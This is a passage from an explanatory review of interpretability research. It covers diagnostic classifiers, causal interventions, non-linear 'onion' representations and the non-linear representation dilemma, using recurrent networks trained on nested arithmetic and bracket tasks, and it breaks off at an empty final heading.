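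Geiger and colleagues also list three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something: it must carry the information, the system must use that information for the task, and the part must be able to be wrong. Classifier accuracy of 93 per cent or more at every length establishes the first condition for the mode in the GRU. The third suggests a test that requires no intervention. If the classifier reads the wrong mode just before a 7, and the network uses the mode it has stored, the final answer should be off by 14. The classifier makes about two such mistakes in each L9 expression, which would give plenty of cases to check. A match would still be only a correlation, but a much more specific one than an overall score.

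If a network follows an algorithm except on a few inputs, a second algorithm with those exceptions written into it would match the network exactly, so on this definition the network strictly implements the second algorithm. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation, since it could be more useful for prediction. The cumulative strategy needs a similar defence because the GRU only approximates it.

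How much a successful swap proves depends on the inputs and on the kind of mapping allowed between network and algorithm. If the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, the test becomes trivial, as Sutter and colleagues proved. If it must be linear, the test can miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, as some small recurrent networks do. Cirillo and colleagues list poor performance when the data change as a general limitation of methods that look for internal mechanisms. A swap that works on left-branching sums may therefore fail on right-branching ones, so researchers should report the two separately.

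Testing every part of a large model separately takes a lot of computation, so many researchers use an approximation called attribution patching. It multiplies the proposed change in activation by the gradient of the output, which assumes that the output changes in proportion to the activation. The approximation is unnecessary for a network with 15 units, which is small enough to test unit by unit.

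### The missing test for the arithmetic network

Hupkes and colleagues took accurate classifier predictions as a sign that the network computes a variable or at least keeps track of it. An interchange intervention could test this directly for the mode. For example, the expression ( 5 - ( 2 + 3 ) ) equals 0. After the second opening bracket, the cumulative strategy has a running total of 5 and a mode of minus. Suppose a researcher stops the GRU at this point, changes the mode to plus, and leaves everything else alone. The cumulative strategy would then add 2 and 3 to the running total and predict 10.

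The edit must change only the direction that holds the mode. The new value can come from the hidden state after ( 5 + ( , which has the same total and the same brackets but a mode of plus. Copying that whole state would not reveal the network's strategy, because the GRU would then continue exactly as it does for ( 5 + ( 2 + 3 ) ) and output about 10 whatever its strategy.

Moving along the mode classifier's own weights could go wrong in the same way as erasure. In the network with units A and B, it would change both, and so alter the total. To prevent this, let $v$ be the weights of the mode classifier and $w$ those of the classifier for the running total. The researcher first removes from $v$ any part that affects the total, and then moves the state along what is left:

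$$u = v - \frac{v \cdot w}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

$$h' = h + \frac{v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h}{v \cdot u}\,u$$

After this edit, the mode classifier gives the same reading as it does for the source, and the reading for the running total does not change. In the example with two units, $u$ correctly points along A alone. All units must also stay between -1 and 1, the range a GRU can produce.

An answer of 10 would be strong evidence that the network uses the direction the classifier found, but it wouldn't rule out the recursive strategy. A recursive network has a minus on its stack at that point, and the mode classifier might be detecting that minus instead. Changing it to a plus also gives 5 + (2 + 3) = 10. Making the edit slightly later distinguishes the two strategies.

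| Edit made after | Rest of the expression | Answer without the edit | Cumulative: current mode becomes plus | Recursive: waiting minus becomes plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( 5 − ( | 2 + 3 ) ) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| ( 5 − ( 2 | + 3 ) ) | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| ( 5 − ( ( 2 | + 3 ) + 4 ) ) | −4 | 2 | 14 |

In the second row, a cumulative network has already subtracted the 2, so the edit affects only the 3. A recursive network hasn't yet combined the bracket with the 5, so the edit changes the sign of both numbers. The third row also tests whether the cumulative network restores its mode when the inner bracket closes. It should retrieve the saved minus and subtract the 4. If the edit had also changed the saved mode, the answer would be 10 instead of 2. The hybrid strategy, which stores bracket values with their signs attached, makes the same predictions here as the cumulative one. Ruling out the hybrid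 would still require comparing partial expressions that are equivalent for the task.

The researcher could run the test on thousands of expressions and compare the change in each answer with the predicted change. One useful control would be to change the mode when the remaining numbers are all zero. This should have no effect, so any change in the answer would mean that the edit simply adds something to the output. Another would be to take the new value from an expression with the same mode but different numbers, which should also make little difference. The researcher could also make edits in random directions to test how easily any edit of that size disturbs the GRU.

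A failure would be harder to interpret. The network might store a second copy of the mode elsewhere, as the English model did with the number of a nearby subject, or it might encode the mode non-linearly, in a way the edit doesn't change. An answer partway between the old and the predicted one would suggest that the direction encodes only part of the mode.

No published study appears to have carried out this test. The work on the arithmetic networks includes classifier scores, plots and masking experiments, but the masking removed weights from the classifiers, not from the networks. The necessary methods have been available since 2018, when members of the same group edited the hidden states of the English model. The experiment would be far easier on the arithmetic networks than it was for English, because they have 15 units and researchers can generate unlimited sums.

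### Training a network towards a strategy

Dieuwke Hupkes and Willem Zuidema proposed another use of the hypothesised variables in a 2017 workshop paper, under the name "symbolic guidance". Instead of only reading these variables from a finished network, the researcher trains the network on them. In its simplest form, this means adding the classifier's error to the ordinary training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{variable}}$$

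The first term measures the error in the final answer. The second measures the error in predicting a quantity such as the running total at every step, and $\lambda$ is its weight. The network is no longer frozen, so training changes its hidden states to make the running total easier to read.

Guidance can show that an architecture can learn a certain kind of solution, and whether that solution helps it generalise. If the 15-unit simple recurrent networks that failed on long sums did well with guidance towards the cumulative strategy, their earlier failure could not have been due to a lack of capacity. Researchers could also check diagnostic classifiers by training some GRUs towards each strategy and seeing whether the classifiers tell them apart.

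But guidance can't reveal what an unguided network does, because it changes the network. For example, Hupkes later used a different signal, which marked the input symbols that networks should attend to while producing their output. The guided networks developed specialised units organised in functional groups, and the unguided ones had no such groups.

Guidance also does not guarantee that the network will use the variable. The second term of the loss rewards the network for making the running total readable, and spare units that do not affect the answer would satisfy it, like the sixteenth unit at the start of this discussion. A guided network therefore needs to be tested with the same interventions as any other.

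### Hupkes's later view of the method

By 2020, Hupkes's claims for diagnostic classification were more cautious than in the first articles. In the closing chapter of the thesis, Hupkes calls it powerful and versatile but points out that it can only test hypotheses the researcher has already thought of. It is also ill-suited to variables that only a complicated classifier can extract. Hupkes recommends comparing rival hypotheses, as in the arithmetic work, instead of relying on the accuracy of a single classifier.

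Hupkes writes that even with a very simple classifier, it may be difficult to establish a causal link between what the classifier extracts and what the network does. Control tasks don't solve this, because a high score on one shows only that the classifier could have computed the information on its own. Hupkes therefore recommends following up a positive result with a different technique, such as an intervention, or ablation if the result points to particular units.

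The same chapter nevertheless states without qualification that the arithmetic networks use a "cumulative shortcut" of counting embedded minus signs. The rival hypothesis did worse, as the recommended comparison requires, but nobody has yet done the follow-up.

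## When the information is not stored linearly

A linear diagnostic classifier can find a value only if one fixed weighted sum of the hidden units tracks that value at every step. The classifier's low score for the current bracket's value therefore shows only that the best GRU doesn't store the value in this form. The GRU could still store it in another form and use it.

Linear classifiers are based on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks store concepts as directions in the space of their activations. There is plenty of evidence for the weak version of the hypothesis, that this is true of some concepts. The strong version is that it is true of all concepts. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a counterexample to the strong version in GRUs.

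### Storing symbols by size

Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols, drawn at random from a set of 30. The network read the sequence and a start marker, then output the symbols in the same order, receiving each output as its next input. Even the smallest networks, with 48 units, repeated 95 per cent of new sequences without a mistake.

When the start marker arrives, the hidden state has to contain the whole sequence. The first hypothesis was that each position has its own subspace, a set of directions that no other position uses. To test this, Csordás and colleagues learned a rotation of the hidden state's axes and assigned each new axis to at most one position. They ran the GRU on two sequences, copied the axes for some positions from one hidden state to the other, and counted the edit as a success only if the GRU then output exactly the corresponding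 mix of the two sequences. The second hypothesis was that each pair of neighbouring symbols has its own subspace. The table gives the success rates for both hypotheses and for a third kind of edit based on size.

| Edit | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the subspace for a position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Swap the subspaces for pairs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
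| Change a symbol stored by size | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The linear hypotheses work for large networks and fail completely for the two smallest sizes. The idea for the third edit came from how the gates behave. In a 1,024-unit GRU, each unit abruptly stops taking in new symbols at its own point in the sequence, so different units preserve different positions. In a 64-unit GRU, all the gates close gradually and together, so every unit takes in a little less of each successive symbol.

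A single unit with a gate can store a sequence. Suppose the unit has to store two symbols, each either a (value 1) or b (value -1). It takes in the first symbol completely. The gate has partly closed by the time the second arrives, so the new state is 70 per cent old state and 30 per cent new value.

| Sequence | Part from the first symbol | Part from the second symbol | Value of the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
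| a a | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| a b | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| b a | −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| b b | −0.7 | −0.3 | −1.0 |

The larger part always determines the sign, so the sign gives the first symbol. For the sequence b a, the unit is at -0.4, and the network outputs b. It then receives this b as its next input and subtracts b's contribution, -0.7, which leaves 0.3. This is positive, so the next output is a. Csordás and colleagues call such codes "onion representations" because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

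A linear classifier can read the first symbol from this unit but not the second. From the unit's highest value to its lowest, the second symbol is a, b, a, b, so any single threshold misclassifies at least one of the four sequences.

With 30 symbols, each symbol has its own vector, and the network adds a smaller multiple of that vector for each later position. To replace the symbol at position $j$, Csordás and colleagues therefore used the edit

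$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^{j} + \beta j + b$$

Here $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are learned vectors for the two symbols, and $s_j$ is the scale for that position, with learned parameters $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ for each unit. The edit succeeded 83 and 87 per cent of the time for the two smallest network sizes. When Csordás and colleagues fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which control how the scale changes with position, accuracy was only 21 per cent.

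This edit's success doesn't prove that a network uses an onion code, because the edit also worked on the largest networks, where each position has its own subspace. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the gates close in order there too, so the edit can imitate what the gates do. The evidence for an onion code is that no other edit worked on the small networks. The swap for single positions was a harder test than the onion edit, since it replaced about half the symbols at once. But the swap for pairs replaced one symbol at a time, as the onion edit did, and still succeeded only 1 per cent of the time.

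On the 64-unit networks, the form of the probe mattered more than its power. A linear probe recovered 1 per cent of whole sequences, and a more powerful non-linear probe recovered only 4 per cent. A probe that decoded and removed one symbol at a time recovered 97 per cent.

A network can also store information as an angle, which Sun and colleagues' circular probe used to read digits. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) lists circles and onions together as schemes in which angle or magnitude matters instead of direction. A circle still lies in its own plane, so a researcher can copy that part of one state into another, whereas an onion code has no separate part to copy.

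### Could the arithmetic GRU do the same?

The arithmetic GRU might use an onion code, but no published study appears to have looked for one. Csordás and colleagues say such codes suit recall in the original order or in reverse, and a stack needs recall in reverse. The recursive strategy would also leave 15 units short of space, because late in a right-branching expression with nine numbers it has to keep 16 quantities: seven unfinished results, seven saved modes, the current result and the current mode.

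Suppose the GRU has read `( 5 - ( 2` and stores both numbers in one unit, scaling the 5 by 1/20 and the 2 by 1/1000. The unit's value is 0.25 + 0.002 = 0.252. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 recovers the 5, and the remainder gives the 2. A linear classifier could multiply the unit's value by 20 and get 5.04, close to the waiting result of 5, but no multiplier recovers the 2. Fitting a separate classifier at each depth wouldn't help either.

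There are two good reasons to doubt that the GRU does this. First, an error of only 0.001 in the unit would turn the 2 into a 1 or a 3, and the GRU's answers are approximate even on expressions it handles well. Second, the arithmetic GRU gives a single answer and never receives its own output. Csordás and colleagues also trained GRUs without this feedback, and these did not learn onion codes at any size. With 64 units, they repeated the sequences perfectly, and a linear probe recovered 89 per cent of the sequences. Nothing in the results suggests that the arithmetic GRU does the peeling internally as it reads closing brackets, though it could.

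The onion edit would be a good way to test whether the GRU uses the recursive strategy. A researcher would learn a vector for each bracket value and a scale for each depth, then use them to change the current value from 2 to 6 after `( 5 + ( 2` and after `( 5 - ( 2`. The GRU would then read `+ 3 ) )`. If it uses the recursive strategy, the first answer should rise from 10 to 14, and the second should fall from 0 to -4. In a cumulative network, the edit could only shift the running total by the same amount in each case, so both answers would move in the same direction. Repeating the test with one scale for all depths would show whether the separate scales matter.

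### A map that makes any algorithm fit

Non-linear methods can find values that linear ones miss, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that allowing non-linear methods without any limit makes the test worthless.

Their proof concerns interchange interventions, which copy part of a network's state from one input to another. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) points out that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions doesn't alone show where the network represents each variable. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, an invertible function that converts the hidden state into new coordinates, and assign each variable its own coordinates. They swap those coordinates and convert the result back into a hidden state.

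Sutter and colleagues proved that for any network and any algorithm for the same task, some alignment map makes every such swap come out as the algorithm predicts. The proof requires five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of sentences and of bracketed sums.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, in every layer.
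- For every layer and every possible answer, some hidden state leads to that answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm, with a unit for each variable in a suitable order and at least one spare unit in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable, and they proved that transformers with random initial weights almost surely meet the second one if numerical precision is unlimited.

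The proof first gives each hidden state a code in which every coordinate identifies the state. Such a code exists because the hidden states are countable and the real numbers are not. Each coordinate therefore determines the value of any variable.

Next, we decide what a swap does. For simplicity, suppose codes have two coordinates, the first of which stands for the bracket value. If the state after `( 5 - ( 2` has the code (17, 17) and the state after `( 9 - ( 6` has the code (42, 42), swapping the first coordinate gives (42, 17). No input produces this code, so the map can convert it into any unused hidden state. Under the recursive strategy, the swap turns the 2 into a 6, so closing both brackets should give 5 - 6 = -1. We therefore choose a state from which the network outputs -1, and choose states for all other swaps in the same way. The network then appears to follow the recursive strategy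 even though the map does the subtraction.

Flexible maps fitted even networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues returned to the same-or-different task with two pairs of objects, using a reversible neural network as the non-linear map. With linear maps, the fit to the algorithm that compares the two relations became much worse in the network's third layer. The fit was nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear maps, which also reached a fit of over 80 per cent on a network with random weights.

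They had similar results with the Pythia language models, which had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm had one variable, the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps fitted this algorithm almost perfectly to untrained models of every size. The largest model only began to learn the task around training step 3,000, yet the most complex map fitted nearly perfectly throughout training. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's performance much more closely.

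For one algorithm, which copies the first object and computes the answer directly from it, no map scored above about 50 per cent on a question with two possible answers. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps. Only this algorithm had the problem, although Geiger and colleagues write more generally that suitable maps were strikingly difficult to find.

### Which maps to allow

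One reply is to restrict the maps, provided the restriction has a reason beyond convenience. For the arithmetic GRU, a reason to prefer linear maps is that each gate and the output layer start from a weighted sum of the hidden units, so the network can use a linearly stored value in a single step. The onion edit shows that a non-linear method can also be justified. The edit is much more constrained than a general non-linear map, its form comes from the way the gates close, and it performs badly when the scales can't vary freely.

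But a linear map is no guarantee either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that changes the output. This could happen in the arithmetic GRU with the spare sixteenth unit from the earlier example, which holds the bracket value and affects nothing. Call the unit's value $U$ and the running total $T$. After `( 5 - ( 2`, $T$ is 3 and $U$ is 2. Suppose the map uses $U$ and $T + U$ as its coordinates, which are 2 and 5. Replacing the first with 6 and converting back gives a running total of 5 - 6 = -1, as if the bracket had contained a 6.

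The network would seem to use the bracket value, although the spare unit still has no effect on it. The trick fails after `( 5 + ( 2`, where the same swap lowers the total from 7 to 3 instead of raising it to 11. Test expressions that all had a minus before the bracket would not reveal this failure.

In the 2026 paper, Sutter and colleagues found a real case in Llama 3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy. They looked for a variable recording whether to carry a one. Switching it off should change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Simple rotations didn't find one, but a slightly more flexible linear map did. When they removed the two dimensions the map found, the model still added with 98.8 per cent accuracy. This is strong evidence that the model hardly needed those dimensions, but not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.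 The model may also store the carry in some other, non-linear way. Sutter and colleagues recommend trying more expressive maps when simple ones fail, and then checking for this kind of false connection.

Editing a network's state can also push it into a state that it never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often do this. Suppose the network's natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. This is harmless if the rest of the network responds as it would to a natural state, but it can activate pathways that normally do nothing. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem in a language model with seven billion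 parameters by penalizing departures from natural states, without making the interventions less accurate.

Such a penalty is useful, but the proof still holds. If some ordinary input makes the network output -1, the map can return a state very close to the one that input produces. The edited state would look natural, although it would still have been selected for the answer it leads to.

### New inputs and useful explanations

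The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues tested this with the Pythia models by fitting the map on one set of names and testing it on another. Accuracy on the new names was low. If the map had captured a real variable for word order, it should have worked with any names.

But the new inputs have to differ in kind from those used to fit the map, because the flexible maps did well on ordinary held-out examples even in untrained networks. For nested sums, a researcher could fit a map on expressions of some shapes and test it on others. Fitting the same kind of map to an untrained GRU would show how much of the score comes from the map alone, much as control tasks do for classifiers.

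Geiger and colleagues connect the proof to an older debate about what it means for a physical system to carry out a computation. An early theory required only that the system's states could be matched, in order, with those of a program. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that almost anything would then count as running almost any program. Many philosophers thought the solution was to require that causes and effects match as well. Sutter and colleagues' result shows that this is not enough if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated, because their maps also match the effects of interventions.

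Geiger and colleagues accept the conclusion. They define implementation relative to a chosen class of maps, and they allow that class to include every map. In this minimal sense, a network does implement all the algorithms that Sutter and colleagues can fit to it, since the map would let someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But Geiger and colleagues think some true claims of this kind explain nothing. Researchers see only a small sample of a network's behaviour, and a good explanation is compact and lets them predict what the network will do in other cases or after more training.

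On this view, the case for linear maps is practical. If a map matches how the network processes information, the same variable is more likely to take the right value on an unfamiliar input. The best class of maps may therefore depend on the kind of network or task. This standard is reasonable, but it means a perfect fit on familiar inputs isn't enough to show that an algorithm explains a network's behaviour.

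Geiger and colleagues cite some evidence that the standard can work. In a 2025 study, Huang and colleagues located variables inside language models and used them to predict how the models would behave on altered versions of a task. One task was to judge whether a price lay between two numbers, and some altered versions changed the currency. The variables helped with predictions where other methods could fail. But the study used only linear maps, so we don't yet know whether variables found with non-linear maps would predict as well.

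## Does the strategy found explain generalisation?

In the abstract of their 2018 article, Hupkes and colleagues write that their GRU follows a strategy resembling the cumulative one, in which the network keeps a running total. They also claim that this strategy explains the network's high accuracy on new expressions, its generalisation to expressions longer than any in training, and its mild loss of accuracy as expressions get longer.

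Accuracy on new expressions is the easiest of these to explain. A network that adds and subtracts as it reads can handle any combination of numbers and brackets. But the recursive strategy would work equally well, so this accuracy suggests only that the network follows some general procedure.

The cumulative strategy may have an advantage on longer expressions because it needs only one total at any length, while the recursive strategy stores more and more unfinished results. This advantage is greatest on right-branching expressions, yet the GRU handles those badly.

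The argument is also partly circular. Any network that answers accurately must retain the running total in some form, so finding the total in L9 expressions partly repeats the finding that the network gets them right. An explanation would have to use evidence from the training lengths to predict how well the network does at other lengths. It would also have to compare networks that generalise with networks that don't, but the published strategy scores cover only the best GRU. If an SRN that failed to generalise had an equally readable running total at the training lengths, the strategy alone could not explain why the GRU generalised.

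The third claim fails as stated. A program that followed the cumulative strategy exactly would make no errors at any length, so the loss of performance on longer expressions must come from how the network approximates the strategy. The classifier scores are little help in explaining that. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) cite the same experiments in *Compositionality decomposed* and write that performance "quickly deteriorates" as expressions grow. Knowing that the network approximates the cumulative strategy doesn't help to decide whether "mild" or "quickly" better describes the same results.

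### How small faults grow

Suppose three networks follow the cumulative strategy, each with one small fault. The first adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 at every number. The second loses 1 per cent of its total at every symbol. The third has a 1 per cent chance of setting the mode wrongly at each operator. The next closing bracket corrects this mistake in left-branching expressions but not in right-branching ones.

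If $k_i$ symbols follow the $i$-th number, the second network's mean squared error is

$$36.7 \sum_i \bigl(1 - 0.99^{k_i}\bigr)^2$$

where 36.7 is the mean square of a whole number from -10 to 10. The table compares the mean squared errors of the three networks' final answers.

| Fault | Three numbers, left-branching | L9L | L9R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error at each number | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Total shrinks at each symbol | 0.19 | 6.2 | 11 |
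| Occasional wrong mode | 2.9 | 12 | 50 |

A linear classifier would find a running total in all three networks. But as left-branching expressions grow from three numbers to nine, the error triples in the first network, quadruples in the third and grows about 33-fold in the second. Only the third network, like the GRU, does much worse on right-branching expressions than on left-branching ones, so mistakes in the mode are a good candidate for the GRU's main fault. Examining individual answers would test this further, because random errors make every answer slightly wrong, while mode mistakes leave most answers exact and a few badly wrong.

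The type of network can affect how well bracket counting generalises to longer sequences. In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) trained networks with a single hidden unit to recognise when every open bracket had been closed. They compared LSTMs, GRUs and networks with ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. The networks were trained on sequences of up to 50 brackets and tested on sequences of 1,000, where the first mistake came on average at about position 917 for the LSTMs, 872 for the ReLU networks and 472 for the GRUs.

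El-Naggar and colleagues also tested the networks on 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones. Most LSTMs failed shortly before the end because their count fell slightly faster than it had risen. The ReLU networks mostly failed at the end, where their count had not quite returned to zero. The GRUs failed soon after the first closing brackets because their count fell in larger steps when it was high. All three designs can fairly be said to count, but the sizes of their steps determine where each one fails.

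*Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (2023) gives exact conditions that a linear recurrent network's weights must meet for it to count correctly. Trained networks came close to these conditions without fully meeting them, and came closer when their training sequences were longer.

Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) explain in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* why errors build up in affine recurrent networks, a class that includes state-space models. They prove that such a network cannot both preserve the differences between the states it has to track and correct errors along the directions that separate them. Tracking works only while the spread within each state is small compared with the gap between states. In their experiments, tracking collapsed when the ratio of spread to gap reached a predictable value.

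A GRU is not affine, so it could push a drifting mode back towards one of two values. The running total is harder to correct, because a total that has drifted from 6 to 7 looks like a correct 7.

Long inputs may also take a network into hidden states it never reached in training. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) supports this explanation with experiments on Mamba-2 language models. After 100 extra training steps with more varied initial states, the models could handle sequences of 32,000 tokens. For sums, the totals hardly grow between L7 and L9, but the maximum number of open brackets rises from six to eight. If unfamiliar states cause the GRU's extra error, it should occur mainly in expressions with seven or eight brackets open at once, whereas accumulated error would also affect shallower expressions.

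*Exactness at Inference* (2026) takes the stricter view that a model generalises outside its training data only if its computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. On this view, a fitted approximation does not generalise, however accurate it is on familiar data. This standard is reasonable for sums of unlimited length, but for L9 it obscures the difference between a GRU whose error rises slowly and an SRN whose error jumps at unfamiliar lengths.

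### Difficult or merely unfamiliar?

Errors add up even at familiar lengths, so a drop in accuracy with length is not necessarily a failure to generalise. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues separated the two with a task in which networks carry out nested instructions on strings of letters, such as repeating or reversing them. They tested an LSTM-based network, a convolutional network and a transformer, training each three times.

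The table gives the results in per cent. The substitutivity and localism scores measure how often two of a network's answers agree, whether or not they are correct. The overgeneralisation score is the highest reached during training, and the other scores are ordinary accuracies.

| Test | What it measures | LSTM-based | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | New examples like those in training | 79 | 85 | 92 |
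| Systematicity | Pairs of instructions never combined in training | 53 | 56 | 72 |
| Productivity | More instructions than in any training example | 30 | 31 | 50 |
| Substitutivity | Same answer after swapping synonyms that were equally common in training | 80 | 95 | 98 |
| Localism | Same answer when the network works out the parts first | 46 | 59 | 54 |
| Overgeneralisation | Applying a general rule to its exceptions | 68 | 79 | 88 |

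In the productivity test, networks trained on examples with at most eight instructions were tested on examples with at least nine. Longer examples are harder anyway, so Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues compared these networks with ones trained on examples of all lengths. The networks trained only on shorter examples did worse at almost every length, so unfamiliarity with long examples explained part of their drop in performance.

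A researcher could easily make the same comparison for sums by training a second group of GRUs on data that included L8 and L9, keeping the total number of expressions the same. If these networks did no better on L9 than the original ones, the mild loss would reflect the difficulty of long sums for a network of this size. Hupkes and colleagues used the same five training lengths throughout, so the two causes can't be distinguished from their results.

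The localism test, which does not use classifiers, compares a network's answer to a whole expression with its answer when the expression is split into steps. For 14 - (2 + 3), the network first computes 2 + 3 separately and then receives 14 - 5. If the two answers differ, the network processes the bracket differently on its own and in context. Matching answers would not be evidence for the recursive strategy, because a network that follows the cumulative strategy exactly would also produce them.

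In the test, all three network designs could apply each instruction almost perfectly to strings of up to five letters, the longest in training, but the LSTM-based network's accuracy fell to zero with six. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues suggest that it had learned separate versions of an instruction for different lengths. If a classifier were tested only on familiar lengths, its results could easily make these separate versions look like one general procedure.

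### Predicting which rule a network has learned

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes using a model's internals on familiar data to predict its behaviour on unfamiliar data, but notes that failures to generalise remain difficult to detect. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested such predictions on a task where two rules fit all the training data.

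The transformers had to accept or reject strings of up to 40 brackets. The first of two possible rules accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The second also requires the brackets to nest properly, so that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones when reading from left to right. The training strings satisfied both rules or neither, while the test strings, such as `) ( ( )`, satisfied only the first.

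Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 transformers, varying the number of layers and attention heads, the penalty on large weights, the initial weights and the order of the data. All were at least 99 per cent accurate on familiar strings. On the test strings, some followed the counting rule and others mostly followed the nesting rule. Eighteen one-layer networks followed neither rule and accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the incorrect ones. So an analysis of familiar strings alone could miss the rule a network follows on other strings.

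The researchers then looked for attention heads that distinguished the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80 per cent of the relevant familiar strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the test strings, as the nesting rule requires. Of the networks that rejected most of the test strings, 68 per cent had such a head.

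In a harder test, the predictor ranked networks that had played no part in its development. Using the heads, it placed a network that followed the nesting rule above one that didn't 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Using only depth, width and weight penalty, it was right 95 per cent of the time. But for combinations of depth and penalty missing from the predictor's data, accuracy fell to 54 per cent using these settings, compared with 73 per cent using the heads. Looking inside the networks was therefore most useful when there were no similarly trained networks to compare them with.

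Li, Kaufmann and colleagues tested whether the heads carried out the nesting rule by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. They grouped the networks by what their heads did on the test strings. Networks with heads that always attended to positions that violated the rule followed it less after the change. Other networks had heads that switched their preference depending on whether the last position violated the rule. These networks followed the rule more after the change, even though having such heads was a sign that a network had learned it.

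This reversal didn't appear when the researchers sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they did for prediction. The intervention then tended to reduce accuracy on the test strings for both types of head. A quarter of the switching heads also changed their behaviour between familiar and test strings. The experiment shows that a pattern can accompany a rule without supporting it, but not that the best predictors generally work against the rule.

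The intervention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by an average of only 0.6 per cent, and its effects on those strings were weakly correlated with its effects on the test strings (0.24). This is a reason to repeat any intervention on the arithmetic GRU with L9 expressions, even if it works as predicted on L7.

In a second task, 79 transformers learned to turn English statements into questions. A similar attention pattern again predicted which rule they used on unfamiliar sentences, but removing it made almost no difference.

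### Choosing the rule through the training data

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used the same bracket task to steer networks towards one rule or the other. They estimated how giving each training string more weight would change the complexity of the two solutions. A solution's complexity means how tightly the training loss constrains the network's weights near it. The theory predicts that training will favour the less complex of two solutions that fit the data equally well.

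Two kinds of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are properly nested except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two extra brackets of one kind, and, counting from the start, closing brackets outnumber opening ones for most of the string. Both rules reject all these strings, so adding them gives a network no direct information about which rule to learn.

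Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks on each mixture and measured how often they followed the nesting rule on the test strings. The average was 31 per cent with the original data, 0.4 per cent with extra almost-nested strings and 50 per cent with extra almost-equal ones. All 100 networks trained with extra almost-nested strings learned to count.

The almost-equal strings had the predicted effect on behaviour, but not for the expected reason. Wang and Murfet had chosen them to make the counting solution more complex, but the strings made both solutions less complex, especially the nesting one.

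These results suggest that the GRU's strategy might also depend on which expressions it was trained on. Someone could test this by training new GRUs with a larger share of right-branching expressions and checking whether they still use the minus-scope shortcut. Each expression would keep the same correct answer, so any change in strategy would have to come from the new mix of training expressions.

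### From algorithm to pattern of errors

Li, Guo and Andreas found a closer link between a strategy and its errors in transformers they trained to track shuffled objects. Besides probing the models, they changed the first shuffle in a sequence, then restored the original activations at one layer for part of the sequence. Each of their four candidate algorithms predicts how much of the sequence must be restored at each layer to recover the original answer.

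The restored activations confirmed the probe results for every network. Each network combined shuffles in progressively larger groups, and some worked out parity first. The order of the training data alone could determine which algorithm a network learned.

All the networks were trained on sequences of 100 shuffles. They were accurate up to about that length and then deteriorated sharply, though those without the parity step generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. The parity-first networks could still give the right parity at lengths where they got the complete order wrong. In the other networks, accuracy on both fell below 98 per cent at the same length. The algorithm therefore helps to explain which part of an answer stays correct as sequences get longer. It doesn't explain the sharp fall in accuracy, since either algorithm could in principle continue well beyond 100 shuffles.

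Li, Guo and Andreas could also influence which algorithm a network learned. First training a network to predict parity led it to learn the parity-first algorithm, even when it would otherwise have tended towards the other one. But in these later experiments they identified each network's algorithm from how it generalised after 10,000 training steps, so the results are evidence about what influences the algorithm, not independent evidence that the algorithm predicts generalisation. The researchers also caution that matching an algorithm's predicted pattern is necessary but not sufficient for implementing it.

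### Predicting individual mistakes

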